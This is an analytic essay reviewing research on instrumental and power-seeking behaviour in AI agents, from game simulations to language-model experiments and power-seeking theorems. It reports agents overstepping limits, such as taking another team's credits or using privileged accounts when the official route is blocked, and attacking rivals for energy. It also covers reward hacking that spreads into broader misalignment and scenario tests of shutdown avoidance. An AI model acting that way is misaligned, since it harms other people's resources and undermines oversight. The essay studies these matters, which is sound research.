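Achievements are an imperfect measure of how much control the agents sought. In one variant, Ji and colleagues left out a correction that makes the reward an estimate of empowerment, and the agents still unlocked more than nine achievements. Another variant unlocked many achievements while its estimated empowerment collapsed.

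### Control over what?

An agent that maximizes empowerment needs a definition of which outcomes count. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues counted only changes in the agent's inventory, because they didn't want the agent to seek precise control over its health, which could include learning how to lose health. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) lists the twelve numbers in this inventory: the amounts of wood, stone, coal, iron, diamonds and saplings, and the counts of tools.

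The agent's gathering is much less surprising given that its reward depended on how many different things it could do to its own stock of materials and tools. Even a useless material would add to the reward if it appeared in the inventory, because picking it up would leave the agent with a detectably different inventory than leaving it behind.

Another experiment by Ji and colleagues shows how much an agent's behavior depends on the definition of empowerment. They put a simulated four-legged "ant" in an arena with a ball. When empowerment covered everything about the ant and the ball, the ant went to the middle of the arena, where it had the most room to move, but it went to the ball when empowerment covered only the ball's position. If they had defined empowerment in Crafter by the agent's location, the agent might have gathered very little.

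The drive for control was built into the Crafter agents, so the experiment shows what such a drive can produce but isn't evidence that agents acquire one when trained on a task. That evidence would have to come from agents that keep their options open more than the task demands, even though their reward gives them no reason to. Theorems on power-seeking address the separate question of what behavior is optimal under ordinary rewards.

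### New layouts and new rules

Crafter generates a new layout every episode, so agents must find trees wherever they happen to be. Both PPO and the empowered agents do this reasonably well. Ji and colleagues evaluated each of their agents in 128 fresh worlds, but they didn't change the rules or the supply of resources, so they didn't test whether an agent can change what it gathers when trees stop being useful.

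An agent could easily have the first kind of robustness without the second. The rule "go to the nearest tree and collect wood" works in every world the generator can make, so training in more worlds wouldn't teach an agent when to stop. Similarly, the key-collectors could find their way through unfamiliar mazes to keys they couldn't use.

The empowered agents have been trained to seek control in general rather than any particular tool. This would plausibly help new agents trained under the new rules, because their reward would reflect whatever now gave them control. It is less clear that it would help a frozen agent, whose policy doesn't recalculate empowerment before each step and may have learned only that wood and tables tend to precede high reward.

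None of these studies compares how task-trained and empowered agents gather materials after the rules change. A fair test would train both kinds in Craftax-Classic, freeze them, and put them in worlds where tables and tools no longer require wood. Researchers would count the wood each agent collected, excluding the first piece because it earns a point in the ordinary game. They would also need to measure how much wood an agent collects by moving at random, and check whether the frozen agents could still make tools. An agent that kept crafting but stopped collecting extra wood would have adjusted to the new rules.

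## Language-model agents in unfamiliar games and resource simulations

A Crafter agent starts with no knowledge of trees or pickaxes and has to learn about both from the game. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text and then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Before it plays the game, it has already been trained on a great deal of human writing about trees, tools and survival. A language model that chooses actions in a game or on a computer is called a language-model agent. Such agents might not share the brittleness of small agents trained in games.

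### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 puzzle games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes tests of general reasoning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. Later levels combine ideas the player had to work out in earlier ones.

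The foundation keeps 110 of the games private and designed them to be unlike the 25 public ones. This makes the test stricter than Procgen, where the unseen levels come from the same generator as the training levels. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. So although the foundation says humans can solve 100 percent of the games, a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

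The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the agent took, the agent's score for that level is

S = (min(1.15, h/a))²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 percent for a level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 percent. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the baseline. An agent that finished only the first level of every game, just before reaching that limit, would score (1/5)² × 1/15, or 0.27 percent.

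When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent on the semi-private set of 55 games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the same set.

Astra also scored 99.9 percent with a different *harness*, the software that passes the screen to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The 62.7 percent comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features for keeping the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compressing long conversations. Critics cited in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that rival developers have no access to this harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that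 many reports compared the 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent on that same harness.

The harnesses differ mostly in memory. With OpenAI's features, Astra scored 96.7 percent even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none." OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for Sol. Once Sol could keep its earlier reasoning, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

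These are frozen-policy tests because the model's network doesn't change during play, so the model has to learn about each game within the episode and remember what it learns. The image-guessing agents of Ghosh and colleagues also did better on new images when they could rule out guesses they had already made. Astra seems to do something similar on a much larger scale. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the steps of its plans in a compact shorthand it invented during play.

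Help that people design for particular games transfers less well to other games. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested them on the rest. In a variant of one game, a hand-built harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent. In another game, the same model scored 0 with and without the harness. Justesen and colleagues found a similar pattern with level generators, where success on levels from one source did little to predict success on levels from another.

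Developers may also have trained their models on large numbers of similar games. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, deliberately or not. It cites a Gemini 3 model that correctly used the benchmark's code for colors, although the prompt didn't include it. Making the private games unlike the public ones reduces this risk but can't rule it out. ARC Prize also points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, which makes them much simpler than the real world.

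Even so, a rise from 0.50 to 62.7 percent in about six months makes it hard to argue that current systems fail in new environments the way a Procgen agent does after training on 200 levels. The ARC-AGI-3 score also penalizes wasted moves, unlike Procgen's reported returns. With OpenAI's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. It is therefore very unlikely to have made long detours for things it didn't need, although the score doesn't record what it picked up.

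### Two agents and no food

Language-model agents can act competently in unfamiliar worlds, which makes it easier to observe what they do with resources there. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight language models into a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents compete for food. The eight models are older and less capable than Astra.

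Each agent lives on a 30-by-30 grid and loses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays still. It gains 50 by stepping onto an energy source and dies when its energy runs out. It can give energy to others, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The instructions explain these rules but don't give the agent a goal. Where energy was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared, though GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also sometimes attacked.

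To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. An agent that stands still survives for about 20 steps, and killing the other agent at the start roughly doubles that. The agents can see only a small area around them, so they don't know that there are no energy sources farther away. In many trials, the pair searched together until both died.

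GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials, and the two Gemini models attacked in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3 percent of trials, although this shortened its life. The same situation led one model to kill and another to share, so scarcity alone doesn't determine what a language-model agent does.

The researchers then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 percent. The table of results shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate falling from 50 percent to zero, but the discussion describes the change the other way around. In preliminary tests, agents behaved similarly whether the instructions said they could "attack and kill" others, "attack and eliminate" them, or just "attack" them.

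Masumori and Ikegami interpret the change in GPT-4o as evidence that its aggression under the original wording reflects a genuine survival instinct. The sample is too small to support this. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, and the reported averages and spreads fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o apparently attacked in five of six trials under the original wording and in one of six with the added sentence. If the sentence made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 percent of the time. Even if the effect is real, an instinct that one sentence can largely suppress is unlike animal drives, which don't depend on how someone describes the situation.

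In another experiment, the researchers told agents to fetch a treasure. When the route was safe, every model except GPT-4o mini did so in all trials. When the route crossed a zone that the instructions described as deadly, four of the eight models complied in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied in every trial. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had never attacked in the scarcity test, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had, so whether a model attacked for energy did not predict whether it would risk death for a task.

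### Five fishers and a lake

Language models that share a resource can also over-harvest it, as the learning agents did in Perolat and colleagues' orchard. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model manage a shared resource for twelve months. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, learn what everyone took, and then discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock never recovers.

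If the lake holds h tons at the start of the month and the agents catch x, the stock returns to at least h when 2(h − x) ≥ h, so they can take up to half. With a full lake, that is 10 tons each. If they each take 12 tons instead, they catch 60 in the first month, and the remaining 40 grows to 80. They catch another 60 in the second month, and the remaining 20 grows to 40. In the third month they catch all 40. Their total is 160 tons, whereas catching 10 tons each per month would have given them 600 over the year.

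Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models in this version and in two mathematically equivalent ones, which involve a pasture and a polluted river. In most cases the resource collapsed, often within the first month. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained it for the full year in 8 of 15 runs (53.3 percent). Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7 percent, and eight of the thirteen models in the main results never did. The models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

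Piatti and colleagues also gave four GPT-4o agents three months to establish a way of sharing, then added a newcomer that knew nothing of their history and had instructions to maximize its own profit. Across all three versions, the survival rate was 33.3 percent (5 of 15 runs), and the average harvest per agent fell from 66 units to about 35. In one run, the newcomer took a large share at first but reduced it after the others objected. These agents could negotiate with an unfamiliar neighbor, whereas a trained Melting Pot agent could respond only with its existing habits or its beam. In general, communication reduced overuse of the resource by 21 percent.

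A model can exhaust a shared resource without being greedy. Models that emptied the resource in the first month got 20 units per agent, out of a possible 120. Piatti and colleagues think that most models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of what they took. Models that were better at forming beliefs about the other agents also sustained the resource for longer, with a correlation of 0.83. On this account, over-harvesting is closer to a capability failure than to greed. But an agent that expects its neighbors to exhaust the resource has a good reason to take as much as it can first, and the total harvest doesn't distinguish this from a failure to plan.

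Adding one warning helped considerably. The warning, given in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), appears just before each agent chooses its catch and states that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a certain amount, which it specifies. Piatti and colleagues based the warning on a theory of moral reasoning in which people ask what would happen if everyone did the same. But it also gives the agents the result of a calculation that many of them couldn't do, so the improvement may have little to do with morality.

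### Seventy-six written scenarios

Researchers also study instrumental behavior other than taking resources such as the food and fish in these simulations. InstrumentalEval (He and colleagues, 2025) uses 76 scenarios to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. A model reads a scenario and describes what it would do. A second model judges whether the first model's answer includes behavior such as avoiding shutdown, breaking into computer systems, making copies of itself or hiding what it is doing. The answers are never carried out, so the test measures only what models write.

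Language models' answers depend heavily on their instructions. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) added one of two short endings to each scenario. One told the model to prioritize completing its objective without interruption and to keep its ability to act. The other forbade deception, resistance to shutdown and similar behavior. A 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 trained to follow instructions showed instrumental behavior in 81.69 percent of its answers with the first ending and 2.82 percent with the second. For the version without this training, the figures were 60.00 and 25.35 percent.

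The ending that favored instrumental behavior came close to asking for it, so instruction-following explains much of this range. Hoscilowicz tested no neutral ending, so we don't know which of the two endings changed the model's usual answers more. Some of the drop also came from refusals, which made up about a fifth of the larger model's answers under the restrictive ending.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the same scenarios to a model at different stages of its training. They used the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released copies from many points in training. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The last stage gives no reward for acquiring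 anything, so a rise in instrumental answers during this stage would suggest that the tendency came from learning to solve problems.

| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
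| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate rose and then fell to less than half of its starting level. Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning started. The peak at step 200 is 6 scenarios out of 76 above the level when reinforcement learning began, and the checkpoints just before and after it are much lower, so some of the peak may be noise. Two models that judged the answers also agreed on only 55 percent of them at step 200, close to the 50 percent expected from coin flips, compared with 88 percent for the final model.

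The fall is better supported. Alparslan and colleagues found it statistically significant in two tests, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family fell from 35.5 percent after learning from examples to 22.4 percent at the end of training. But they limited answers to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If the model learned to reason longer, more of its later answers may have been cut off before they reached a plan the judge could flag.

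Taken at face value, the result is evidence against the idea that all reinforcement learning pushes a model toward acquiring power. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that checking answers to math problems gives a model little reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown. The game experiments are consistent with this, since agents in Gathering learned to fight only where removing a rival got them more apples. The result does not show what would happen if developers trained a language model on long tasks in which money, computing power or access made success more likely.

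### Shortcuts on a working computer

An agent may not carry out a plan it describes. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, therefore gave ten models real tools on simulated office computers and recorded what they did. In one of seven tasks, the agent has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It can reduce the service's costs and request more money, or take credits from another team without the required approval. In another task, it has to submit a job before a deadline and can use someone else's privileged account.

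Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues made eight versions of each task and ran every model three times on each version, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. The table gives the rate for each version, calculated from the reported totals and differences. Each row covers 210 runs.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
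| Same, but the agent is monitored | 6 | 2.9% |
| Same, but the rule is vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Success is critical, with existential framing | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The agents took the shortcut far more often when they couldn't finish the task any other way. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference, whereas one sentence appeared to change GPT-4o's behavior a great deal in the food simulation. This suggests that in realistic tasks, what an agent can achieve by acquiring something may matter more than how dramatic the instructions are.

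The version with a permitted but useless shortcut is the closest test here to putting a bridge over the mouse's ditch. The agents took the credits or used the privileged account in only one of 210 runs, compared with 17 runs when the shortcut was useful and equally permitted. Agents in Keys and Chests kept collecting keys that had stopped being useful, while the language-model agents mostly left useless resources alone. By the reasoning of Ward and colleagues, this is evidence that the language-model agents took resources as a means to finishing the task.

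The agents' behavior before taking the shortcut supports this. The researchers reviewed the 86 cases and confirmed a shortcut aimed at completing the task in 83, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first. When that route was blocked, the model GLM-5.1 used another team's budget to cover a 500-credit shortfall and described this as protecting the service. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

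Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the cases. In a follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. A reminder of the policy, a clear limit in the prompt, and an approved way to report the problem each reduced this to 4 of 18.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also looked for signs that the agents knew they were being tested. They found clear signs in 11 runs, though an agent could suspect a test without saying so in writing. The tasks are also too short to show whether an agent that takes 500 credits to cover a 500-credit shortfall would keep taking credits the next month, after the budget had recovered.

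### When cheating spreads

In the examples so far, the models' behavior has depended mostly on their immediate situation, but habits from training can also carry over into situations that have little to do with that training. One such habit is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, for example by tampering with the tests meant to check a program. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, models that learned to reward hack also began to misbehave in other ways.

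*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes the same pattern in a later set of training runs. When a model began to reward hack, its scores on separate tests of misaligned behavior rose clearly, but they did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. This is nearly the opposite of brittleness, because a model that learns to cheat on its tasks may also start to behave badly in other kinds of situations. By comparison, the agent that learned to run right in CoinRun kept one habit in altered levels of one game.

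How developers describe hacking during training strongly affects whether it leads to broader misalignment. In some runs, the training prompts presented hacking as compatible with being an aligned model, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. These models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to. The reward for hacking therefore can't by itself explain the broader misalignment. One plausible explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions also learns to act like the sort of character who cheats, and that permission to hack breaks this association.

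Teaching the model that hacking is acceptable doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the wider misalignment. The researchers also trained a model on invented documents that expressed this belief. The model then stated the belief much more often than the original model did, even when questioners argued against it, but the paper's subtitle reports that the training did not prevent the misalignment. A model's statements about cheating therefore don't reliably predict what it will do after learning to cheat.

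The experiments concern misalignment in general and don't isolate acquisition, so we can't infer from them that a model trained to hoard in one game would hoard in another. But they do make it risky to assume that a habit learned in a narrow setting will stay there, even though the key-collectors' preference for key-like objects might suggest that it would.

### Learned from people

Before one of its attacks, an agent in the food simulation sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Masumori and Ikegami think the survival behavior comes from human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to get food, avoid danger and deal with rivals. A language model trained on that writing may reproduce this behavior whenever a prompt mentions energy, death and a neighbor it can kill.

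This makes language models a poor test of whether acquisitive behavior arises without human influence. The hiders that locked away ramps are better evidence, because they began with random networks and had no stories to imitate. Even the office experiment leaves this question open, because its agents took resources mainly when they needed them, as people do, and a good imitation of a person under pressure would show the same pattern.

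Comparing different training stages of the same model avoids part of the problem, because the original training text stays the same. If instrumental answers had kept becoming more common during OLMo's reinforcement learning, imitation alone would have been a weak explanation. But later training can also make a model more or less likely to use patterns it already picked up from text, so a change in either direction wouldn't prove that it had learned something new.

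A more direct test would remove the human associations. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have no words or recognizable objects, and the best agents can now work out their rules. Researchers could add colored squares that help a player pass one obstacle and have no use afterward, then count how many the agent collects once the obstacle is gone. If the agent kept collecting them, its behavior would be hard to explain as imitation of human stories about hunger or greed.

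The origin of the behavior matters less to someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a budget. GLM-5.1 moved the other team's credits, and that team would be just as unable to use them if the model had learned to do this from accounts of office life. The origin is more useful for predicting when the behavior will happen again. An agent that imitates people should respond strongly to the kind of story a situation resembles, while one that has learned the value of resources should respond mainly to whether the resources help.

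## What toy results can and cannot show about more capable AI

People who worry about powerful AI sometimes cite small simulated worlds as evidence. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) cite a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which nobody rewarded the hiders for building shelters. They conclude that the agents learned to use tools "as an instrumental goal, which made them more powerful." They think it reasonable to expect that more intelligent agents might also seek power and resources, since these are useful for many purposes.

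### Four premises

Hendrycks and colleagues don't spell out every step between the arena and the wider world, but the argument seems to need four premises:

1. In simulated worlds, agents have learned to gather or control objects although nobody rewarded them for it.
2. They learned this because it helped them get what the researchers did reward.
3. Controlling resources will also help more capable agents with many of the tasks people give them.
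4. Training will tend to produce agents that do what helps, including in situations that training didn't cover.

If all four are true, we should expect more capable agents to acquire resources and control unless developers prevent it.

The evidence for premises 1 and 2 is good. Hiders learned to lock away ramps in several versions of the arena, and agents in Gathering fired at rivals mostly when food was short. Ramp-locking is a better example than the shelters that Hendrycks and colleagues mention, because it deprives the seekers of something they could use. Carlsmith (2022) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that competing agents have reason to control what their opponents could use, as well as what they can use themselves.

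The experiments provide much less support for premise 3, which is about the world outside the simulation, and premise 4, which is about how learned behavior carries over to new situations. Hendrycks and colleagues call their case for concern "plausible but not certain." They think agents with simple, easily achieved goals might gain little from more control, and they expect more power-seeking from agents with ambitious goals and little supervision.

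They also suggest that an agent could come to value power for its own sake if having power often coincided with success in training, as people can come to want money they don't plan to spend. The key-collecting agents are the closest toy example of this, but the Monster Gridworld agents trained on longer episodes showed no sign of valuing shields for their own sake.

### The brittleness objection

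A skeptic could reply that these agents never learned that resources are useful. The Pong agent lost badly when its opponent stood still, and ordinary Heist agents trained on 200 levels did no better than random play on new ones. Agents like these seem to have learned reactions tied to the details of one game, some of which happen to involve keys or boxes. Such reactions don't satisfy premise 4, which requires a tendency that carries over to new situations. Where acquisition did carry over, as in Keys and Chests, it was a mistake that wider experience would have corrected. The skeptic would conclude that neither case gives us a tendency to project onto a more capable system.

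Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar objection, though he emphasizes the agents' simplicity rather than how easily they fail. He accepts that an agent trained on a game of keys and chests may learn to pursue keys. But he argues that such mistakes become rarer and less extreme as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments, as they do in people. He thinks a language model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is unlikely to make this mistake.

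To support this, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests. It said no, because the game gives points only for chests. This is weak evidence, since what a model says about a strategy doesn't reliably predict what it will do. The question also describes a stranger mistake than the one the key-collectors made. They did open chests but picked up too many keys, which an agent could do even if it agreed that keys without chests are worthless.

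In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found examples of goal misgeneralization only in demonstrations, not in systems in use. Some relied on crude differences between training and testing, such as always putting the cheese in the same corner during training and moving it for the test. She concluded that the evidence of AI systems seeking power was weak, but she was writing before experiments such as the one in which agents on simulated office computers took another team's credits.

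Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI. Several said experiments were only a small part of why they were concerned. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, guessed that she put about 60 percent of the weight on theoretical arguments and 40 percent on examples. Even refuting all the toy evidence would therefore leave much of the case for concern in place.

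### Counting the goals that favor more options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) presented the best-known theory of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They asked which action would be best if we knew how an environment worked but not the agent's reward. Their theory does not involve trained agents.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to one end state, in which the agent is switched off for good. The right path leads to a junction where the agent can choose any of three other end states. Its reward depends only on where it ends up, not how long it takes. If we draw each end state's reward independently from the same distribution, each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies on the right with probability 3/4.

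If the fork instead divides the four end states into two pairs, each path has a 1/2 probability of being best. With one end state on the left and 99 on the right, going right is best 99 percent of the time. The agent is the same in all three cases, so the tendency comes from the structure of the environment.

Turner and colleagues don't need the rewards to be random. Any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to the state on the left in 6 of these and to a state on the right in 18. When they say that "most" reward functions favor keeping options open, they mean that for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favor the larger set of options as favor the smaller one.

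They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the best return the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. E is the average over the reward functions we consider possible. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

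If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the switched-off state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single reward. A junction leading to two end states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two rewards, and one leading to nine has a power of 0.9. A tenth end state would raise this only to about 0.91. In this example, each new option increases power, but by less than the one before. An agent that already has many options would gain little by working hard to get another.

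The theorem requires the options on one side to include a copy of the options on the other, matched by relabeling the states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this symmetry is hard to satisfy exactly. They prove another, more widely applicable version for agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. This version compares only the states where the agent can settle, and they conclude from it that such agents usually avoid being switched off.

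The same reasoning applies to the mouse and its ditch. A mouse with a plank can end up on either side of the ditch, while one without a plank has to stay on the near side, so most ways of placing rewards on squares favor fetching the plank if the detour loses little reward. When the ditch already has a bridge, a plank doesn't let the mouse reach any new squares, and the argument for fetching it no longer applies. So far, the theory supports acquisition only where it is useful.

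That changes if we count "on this square with a plank" and "on this square without one" as different end states. With six loose planks, the mouse could finish holding any number from none to six, so six sevenths of the end states involve holding at least one. Most reward functions over these states would favor picking up planks even with the ditch bridged. Whether the theory predicts hoarding therefore depends on what we include in a state, much as the empowered agents' behavior in Crafter depended on which outcomes counted toward their reward.

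Turner and colleagues' results apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and few trained networks meet these conditions. They also note that some rearrangements of a reward function may be much more likely in practice than others, since designers try to choose good rewards. They describe an environment where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. Based on their results, they conjecture but do not prove that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, which is the claim closest to the worry about acquisition.

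### From optimal agents to trained ones

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents are optimal. It requires only that an agent's decision-making process be *retargetable*. This means that whenever the process leads to an outcome in a set A, we could rearrange its inputs, such as the rewards, so that it leads to an outcome in a set B instead.

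Their first example is a simplified version of Pac-Man with three outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. Suppose the rewards are 10 for the ghost, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, so the agent goes to the ghost. If we swap the ghost's reward with the cherry's, or with the apple's, the agent stays alive. These swaps match every reward function that favors death with two that favor survival, and no two that favor death share a match. The agent therefore survives under at least two thirds of the rearrangements. With n such swaps, the share is at least n/(n + 1), leaving ties aside.

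Turner and Tadepalli then consider Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects treasure. DQN, an early deep-learning method, explores too poorly to leave the first room. No change to the rewards can send it elsewhere, so it isn't retargetable. A method that can reach three more rooms is retargetable. If it stays in the first room because keys are worth more than swords, swapping the two rewards sends it out to fetch a sword.

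This partly answers the brittleness objection. A weak agent may show no tendency to seek power because it can't reach the outcomes that would require power. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods are generally more retargetable, in which case the tendency would strengthen as agents improved. But this part of their argument is speculative. They don't yet know how to apply their main theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states, which fairly describes most real ones.

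Another problem with counting reward functions is that developers don't pick them at random, and training rules many of them out. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore count only *training-compatible* goals, which are those that fit what the agent learned to do in training. In CoinRun, for example, these include both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

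Suppose a trained robot arrives in a new building, where it can switch itself off or go to any of nine rooms and stay there. Since it never encountered these states in training, we can rearrange their rewards without changing what it should have done in training. If switching off is the best choice under a goal that fits its training, being off must have a higher reward than being in any of the rooms. Swapping that reward with the reward for any one room produces another goal that fits its training, but this one favors staying on. There are nine such swaps, so at least nine tenths of the goals that fit its training favor staying on.

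This works only if the robot is patient enough to value staying in a room more than visiting it once, and no reward is negative. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the robot has learned a goal, that this goal is a random draw from those compatible with its training, and that the robot can't return from the new situation to any situation it saw in training.

Experiments give some reason to doubt that the choice is random. Brown and Young found that maze agents choose among unfamiliar objects partly by their resemblance to objects from training. A real network therefore carries patterns over from training instead of assigning new values to everything it hasn't seen. This could lower a robot's chance of avoiding shutdown below nine in ten, for instance if it had often stopped on request during training. It could also raise that chance if training had always rewarded the robot for carrying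 on.

The assumption that nothing in the new situation leads back to what the agent saw in training also becomes less realistic as training gets broader. It is more realistic for a robot that has seen only one building than for a system trained on much of what people have written.

### Useful to have, but would the agent take it?

Thorstad argues that even correct theorems of this kind wouldn't establish much about what agents will do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The claim that power is useful for most goals is therefore weaker than the claim that most agents will pursue it, and weaker still than the claim that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity. Premises 3 and 4 need the same distinction. The agents in toy worlds don't test it well,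 because most had only one goal; a hider, for example, loses no points for hindering the seekers.

He also challenges the counting with an example he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single switched-off state with a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. The fork example had three end states on the right and one on the left. If twelve dream states replace the one on the left, the best of the fifteen is a dream state 80 percent of the time. By the same reasoning used to predict that agents would avoid shutdown, most of them should now choose Dreamland.

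If the prediction is right, developers can easily make agents harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another, then the number of states doesn't settle what agents will prefer, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown. This seems to be a strong objection to treating the theorems as forecasts. It is a weaker objection to the more modest idea that an agent with goals in the outside world will usually find control over that world useful, since counting sheep doesn't help an agent that wants to deliver a package.

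Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends something like this modest idea. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals, but concludes that it may not help us predict much. Suppose an agent can take either a key to the red door or a key to the blue door, but not both. We can't say which key gives it more power unless we know what it wants. If it could take both at no cost, it would never be worse off for doing so, but many real choices are probably more like having to choose one key. Tarsney thinks the idea has more predictive value for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. No agent in a toy world has been in a comparable position.

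### What broader training removes

The toy agents are brittle largely because researchers trained them on so little. Procgen agents trained on ten thousand levels did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones, and language models can now play games unlike any they were shown. We shouldn't expect capable systems to lose a behavior just because their surroundings look different.

But broader training also reduced surplus collecting. Agents in Keys and Chests mostly stopped gathering useless keys when about a tenth of their training mazes had more keys than chests. So anyone who attributes brittleness to narrow training should also expect broader training to reduce this kind of hoarding. Thorstad's position is well supported here, provided that training includes situations in which collecting a surplus lowers the agent's reward.

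Broad training removes useless acquisition but leaves useful acquisition in place. An agent that has learned when keys help will still fetch them in those cases, probably more reliably than before. Correcting a wasteful habit also doesn't teach an agent to leave other people's property alone. The language-model agents in the office experiment fit this pattern. They almost never took a useless shortcut, but they took forbidden shortcuts much more often when they had no other way to finish the task.

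Developers can also penalize agents for taking what they shouldn't. Carlsmith thinks that training will presumably select strongly against power-seeking that people can observe, and perhaps against the thinking behind it. Keys and Chests had no such penalty, since nobody in the game owned the keys. None of the game experiments address how well this training works when people can't observe what the agent does.

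### One agent's failure and the next agent's training

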